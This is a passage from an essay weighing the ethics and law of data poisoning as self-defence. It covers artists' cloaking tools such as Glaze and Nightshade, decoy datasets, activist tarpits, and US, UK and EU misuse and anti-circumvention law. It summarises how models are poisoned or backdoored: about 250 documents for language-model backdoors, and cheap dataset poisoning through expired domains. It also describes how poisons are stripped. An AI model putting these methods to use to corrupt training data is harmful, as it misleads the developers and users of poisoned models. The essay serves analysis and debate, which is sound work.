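Brunton and Nissenbaum concede that obfuscation is a form of dishonesty, so they require the obfuscator to have a good cause, keep the damage in proportion, and look for a less harmful method. They answer the charge that obfuscation pollutes data by arguing that this is wrong only if the data serve something more important than what the obfuscator is protecting. Polluting an advertising profile would probably be acceptable by that standard, but polluting a public health database might be wrong. They also find it easier to justify spoiling one's own data than spoiling other people's or disabling a whole system.

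*Hiding in Plain Sight* (the book review, not the distillation paper of the same name) finds that Brunton and Nissenbaum overstate the need for obfuscation and understate its drawbacks. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, another review, says obfuscation provides second-best privacy at most, because good rules and well-designed systems would protect people better. That is a strong argument for better rules, but it doesn't help someone who needs protection before those rules exist.

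In *POTs* (2018), Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues extend the argument from privacy to other harms. They propose "protective optimization technologies", which people outside a system use to counter its effects on them. These people know best how the system harms them, and they don't need its owner to cooperate.

One of their examples is Leonia, a town in New Jersey where the navigation app Waze sent drivers through local streets to avoid a busy highway. The town temporarily closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues calculated where the town should slow traffic instead, for example with speed bumps. Without changes, Waze would send drivers through town once highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If trips along the chosen streets took up to 75 percent longer, this would not happen until highway traffic slowed to 19 miles per hour.

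In another example, which uses poisoning directly, volunteers take out loans and repay them so that a bank's model learns to approve similar applicants who have little money. In a simulation based on 1,000 German loan records, ten such loans led the model to wrongly reject nine fewer applicants in the target group.

Both methods move harm to other people. Leonia's residents would drive more slowly, and the traffic would probably go through other towns. The bank would lend more to people who can't repay. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge these effects and add that in an arms race, the side with the most knowledge and resources is likely to win. This worry is realistic, since anyone who can build a cloaking tool for artists can also build one for a large company.

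The argument for self-defence is strongest when the victim has little legal protection. Copyright protects a specific picture but not an artist's style, as the University of Cambridge notes, so an illustrator often can't sue someone who imitates her. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports that a US court confirmed earlier rulings that people can't sue over language model training for unjust enrichment either, because federal copyright law takes precedence.

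### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay by three Monash University academics that first appeared in The Conversation, presents poisoning as protest, citing Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat in Alabama and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The essay argues that if governments let AI companies override people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work, breaking the law to resist them can be justified. It quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

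Rawls's definition of civil disobedience is narrower than this comparison suggests. It requires a public appeal to the community's sense of justice, made by people who show their respect for law by accepting the legal consequences. Parks did this, but the members of Poison Fountain are anonymous, and a decoy dataset works only while its author keeps the deception secret. An artist who openly labels her pictures as poisoned comes closer to Rawls's definition, although she may not be breaking any law. Secret poisoning is more like the salt in the sugar bowls, which is sabotage and needs a different defence.

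The essay also recognises that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoned models could in practice cause more of the harm that the protesters object to. In a reply, Wilkowski doubts that poisoning counts as resistance at all, because cloaking tools work only for people who know about them and use them, which does little to change how the industry treats creative work. This is a good objection to poisoning as a political strategy, but not to using it to protect one's own portfolio, which doesn't require changing the industry.

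### What opponents object to

The most serious objection is that poisoning can harm bystanders. Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison*, a Canadian analysis of Nightshade, points out that poisoned pictures can end up in the training data of models whose developers obtained consent from artists. Those developers would then pay to repair damage intended for someone else. False technical text could do more harm, since people might follow it.

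Poisoning can also amount to private punishment. A court hears both sides, sets a penalty and can correct its mistakes, but a poisoner decides alone who is guilty and can't remove the poison afterward. In Katko v. Briney (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple whose shotgun trap had injured a trespasser in their empty farmhouse. The couple were free to lock the door, but not to protect property with a trap that might maim someone.

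A cloak that only makes a picture useless for training is more like the lock, because it denies the trainer a benefit but otherwise leaves the model unchanged. Nightshade is closer to the trap, because it damages the model's existing ability to generate images of dogs, although damaging a model is much less serious than injuring a person. This distinction seems more useful than asking whether the poisoner acted in self-defence, because both kinds of tool can be used that way.

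Opponents also worry that poisoning pollutes a shared resource. This concern applies to the public web and the open datasets that universities build from it, but not to one company's private training set. Brunton and Nissenbaum's reply is strong for the company's dataset but weak for the open ones, where some of the harm falls on students and public researchers.

Finally, people with worse motives can use the same tools and the same excuses. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of either of two large image datasets for about $60 by buying expired web addresses that the datasets still listed. States are interested too. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) describes data poisoning as possibly central to military operations that use AI and cites earlier legal studies of such operations, including one on the powers of US forces to carry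 them out. Propagandists don't need artists to set a precedent, but if the public comes to accept secret poisoning for good causes, it will be harder to condemn a government that claims its own cause is good.

### Four cases

These arguments give different answers depending on who does the poisoning.

| Case | Does the poisoner own the data? | Is the target culpable? | Can bystanders avoid the harm? | Is there a milder means? |
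|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artist cloaks her own work | Usually | Imitators often are, companies disputably | Mostly | Opting out, which imitators ignore |
| A platform cloaks users' photos | No, it has a licence | As above | Only if it informs users and gives them clean copies | Asking users, blocking scrapers |
| A laboratory publishes a decoy dataset of dangerous knowledge | Yes, it wrote the data | Only some of those who download it | Not without a warning that exposes the decoy | Publishing nothing, or vetting readers |
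| Activists feed errors to every scraper | Usually, on their own sites | Only some | People who use the models can't | Blocking or slowing down crawlers |

The artist has the best case. She changes only her own pictures, and anyone who wants clean ones can ask her for a licence. In the European Union she also has a milder option against companies, because Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive lets rightsholders opt out of commercial text and data mining, as *A Thousand Times No* (2025) discusses. A company that respects the opt-out won't train on her cloaked pictures. Someone who wants to imitate her will ignore it, and cloaking is then a proportionate response, though often an ineffective one. Nightshade is harder to justify because it damages the model for everyone who uses it.

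A platform can't claim to be the weaker party. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes how platforms use their contracts with consumers to license users' content for AI training. A platform could therefore cloak the public copies, keep the originals and sell them to an AI company, while telling users it was protecting them. A photographer would have to get clean copies from the platform to fine-tune a model on her own pictures. Most of these problems disappear if users agree to the cloaking and can download their originals. The note proposes that states use consumer protection law to require users' consent before AI training, which would be an even milder remedy.

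A laboratory that publishes a poisoned dataset as a decoy has the best motive for sabotaging training but the weakest justification, because the dataset misleads everyone who downloads it. Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where the victim is hiding, but most people disagree, and few would object to a decoy that deceived only someone planning an attack.

The high stakes could still justify the deception if the decoy prevented attacks that withholding the information would not. But O'Brien and colleagues found no clear gain from adding false documents to a filtered training set, which suggests that it would not. It would be easier to defend police giving false instructions to a suspect who had already tried to buy dangerous material, because this resembles other undercover operations and nobody else would see the instructions.

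The main problem with the activists' approach is that it doesn't distinguish between targets. A university's crawler gets the same errors as one from a company accused of theft. Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, and a fairer scheme would affect only crawlers that ignore the request. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also describes tarpits such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. If a tarpit catches only crawlers that have ignored such a request, their operators have at least had a warning. The tarpit's pages might still end up in training data, but they are not designed to teach a model particular errors.

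### Computer-misuse law and contracts

The legal position of people who poison data is mostly untested. Courts don't appear to have decided yet whether publishing poisoned files on your own website is an offence.

**United States.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. Someone who broke into a company's systems and altered its training data would clearly be at risk. The artist's position is much better because the company's crawler downloads the file from her site. She can also say she wanted to protect her style, not damage a model. Poison Fountain's members would find that harder to argue, given their stated aim.

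In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data. Recklessness is enough, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the poisoner meant to cause damage. But it is unclear whether publishing a picture on one's own site is an unauthorised act in relation to the computer of a company that later copies it.

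The European Union's AI Act requires developers to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, as the Monash essay notes. Under an amendment that The National Law Review reported in July 2026, these duties will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. The requirement doesn't settle whether a poisoner has broken the law.

The Allard analysis considers Canadian moral rights, which let authors object to changes that harm their honour or reputation. An artist who cloaks her own work raises no moral rights issue, because she chose the change herself. A photographer could in principle object if a platform cloaked her pictures, but a change that viewers barely notice would rarely harm her reputation. According to the analysis, an AI company probably could not claim the same right for its model.

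Professional opinion is divided. Bick (2024), writing for US lawyers, calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique", while the Monash academics warn that criminal penalties may apply in the US and the UK. Neither view has the authority of a court ruling.

The Monash essay adds that interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. But a contract normally binds only the people who accept it, so these terms wouldn't normally apply to an artist who has never used the company's products. Someone who uploads a decoy to a dataset-sharing site has probably accepted that site's rules.

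### Liability for damage

*Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, by Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, surveys the legal claims that victims of poisoned training data could bring under US law. It is scholarly opinion, written with substantial help from ChatGPT. The three had malicious poisoners in mind, but the same rules would apply to someone who poisons data defensively.

The most obvious claim is fraud. The victim must prove that the poisoner made a false statement about something important, knew it was false and intended to deceive, and that the victim reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A laboratory that published decoy instructions would meet the first conditions by design. If a chemist followed the instructions and was injured, the laboratory could argue that it meant to deceive only criminals. The chemist might reply that the laboratory released the file to everyone and knew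 that honest people would read it.

Proving the cause would be harder if the chemist got the instructions from a model, because the model's answer might come from thousands of documents. Tomlinson and colleagues expect similar difficulty with libel claims when a model trained on planted falsehoods damages someone's reputation. They also suggest nuisance, which normally protects the use of property, and compare poisoned data to a neighbour's stereo that drowns out birdsong. A court would have to extend the law considerably to accept that comparison.

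US courts can be reluctant to hold publishers liable for wrong information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on it, because the publisher had no duty to check the contents. The laboratory could not rely on this ruling with much confidence, since it would have introduced the errors itself. An artist faces much less legal risk, because a cloaked picture gives its viewers no false information and is very unlikely to injure anyone.

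### Is it illegal to remove a cloak?

If removing a perturbation were illegal, a weak cloak might still deter companies. The relevant US law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to protect digital locks. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) explains that it treats two kinds of lock differently:

- An access control keeps people from getting at a work without the owner's authority, as encryption does. Breaking one is illegal.
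- A copy control lets people see or hear a work but restricts what they do with it. The law bans trade in tools for breaking copy controls, but not the act of breaking them. Congress left this gap because copying is sometimes lawful fair use.

A cloak doesn't look like an access control, because anyone who visits the page can see the cloaked picture. It isn't much of a copy control either, because people can still copy the file, and the cloak only makes the copy less useful for training. Someone who distributes a purifier might still face a claim under the ban on circumvention tools. The claimant would have to show that the cloak effectively protects a right that copyright gives the artist. That is difficult for a tool like Glaze, which protects an artist's style, because copyright generally doesn't cover style.

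No court has ruled on cloaks so far. The closest rulings concern barriers to downloading, and they conflict. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* quotes a 2017 ruling from California that the ban on breaking access controls does not cover technology that permits access but restricts copying. A different federal court found that Yout, a service for saving audio from YouTube, got around an access control, even though anyone can play the videos. Yout's appeal was still pending in November 2025.

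Record companies have brought a similar claim against Suno, a music generator, for allegedly taking songs from YouTube to train its model. Suno argued that the claim was hopeless because YouTube restricts copying, not access. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026) reports that the judge let the companies amend their complaint in August 2026. The claim can therefore proceed, though it may still fail. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, separately question whether such claimants have suffered the kind of injury that lets them sue in federal court.

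Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour wide access to knowledge, thinks AI training is probably fair use and opposes using section 1201 to stop it. This view has a drawback for artists, because if the law doesn't protect cloaks, a company can legally remove them from every picture it collects.

Keyed datasets have a better claim to protection. The statute defines an access control partly as a measure that requires information or a process, applied with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Peng and Chen's lock requires a key to recover the original colour values. A court would still have to decide whether seeing a slightly altered version of the work already counts as access to it.

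It is also doubtful whether section 1201 would protect an immunized model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) considers developers who train a model not to reveal copyrighted text and then sue people who get around this training. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether such safeguards count as technical measures under the law.

European law is more promising for protectors. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects technology that restricts acts the rightsholder has not authorised, expressly including copy controls and transformations of a work. An artist who has opted out of data mining could argue that her cloak restricts unauthorised use. But the measure must achieve its protective purpose, and a trainer could point out that ordinary image compression removes much of the cloak.

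Circumvention law would probably do little to deter malicious fine-tuners in any country. Someone willing to make illegal sexual images at home won't be put off by a further offence that is almost impossible to detect. The law matters more for companies and for sites that share purification tools openly.

### Publishing poisons and ways to remove them

Researchers who publish a poisoning method help attackers as well as protectors. Ben Zhao of the Nightshade team admitted in an interview reposted in AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* that people might misuse the technique, but he thought attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to the largest models. His 2023 estimate is less reassuring for language models now that Souly and colleagues have planted backdoors with about 250 documents.

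Tomlinson and colleagues call their article an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information that could help someone cause harm. They published it anyway because developers can't guard against a threat they don't know about, while malicious people would probably think of it themselves. This argument is convincing for a general description but weaker for a finished tool, which saves an attacker the work of building one.

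Research on defeating protections raises the opposite problem. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, acknowledge that their method could help people copy artists' styles. They argue that the research is necessary because the method is so simple. It compresses the pictures, trains more often at some noise levels than others, and ignores parts of each picture when computing the loss. If steps like these defeat a poison, a capable imitator could find them too, and artists who rely on the poison should know that. The Cambridge researchers behind LightShed likewise say they want to help artists get tools that withstand skilled opponents.

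Publishing a way to defeat cloaking harms artists whose cloaked pictures are already online, even if researchers tell the tool's makers first, as Hönig and colleagues did with Glaze. But if researchers kept it secret, artists would go on posting new work under a protection that skilled imitators may already know how to remove.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) covers the case closest to a decoy dataset. The experiments tested whether planted datasets could lead AI systems that carry out scientific research to false results. The team put no poisoned data on the public internet and used software that supplied it only to the systems under test. Other researchers must ask for a password to get the data. The team regards this approach as the only ethical way to test poisoning under realistic conditions. A laboratory that released a decoy publicly would be doing what the team avoided, and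 it would need strong evidence of a benefit to justify that.
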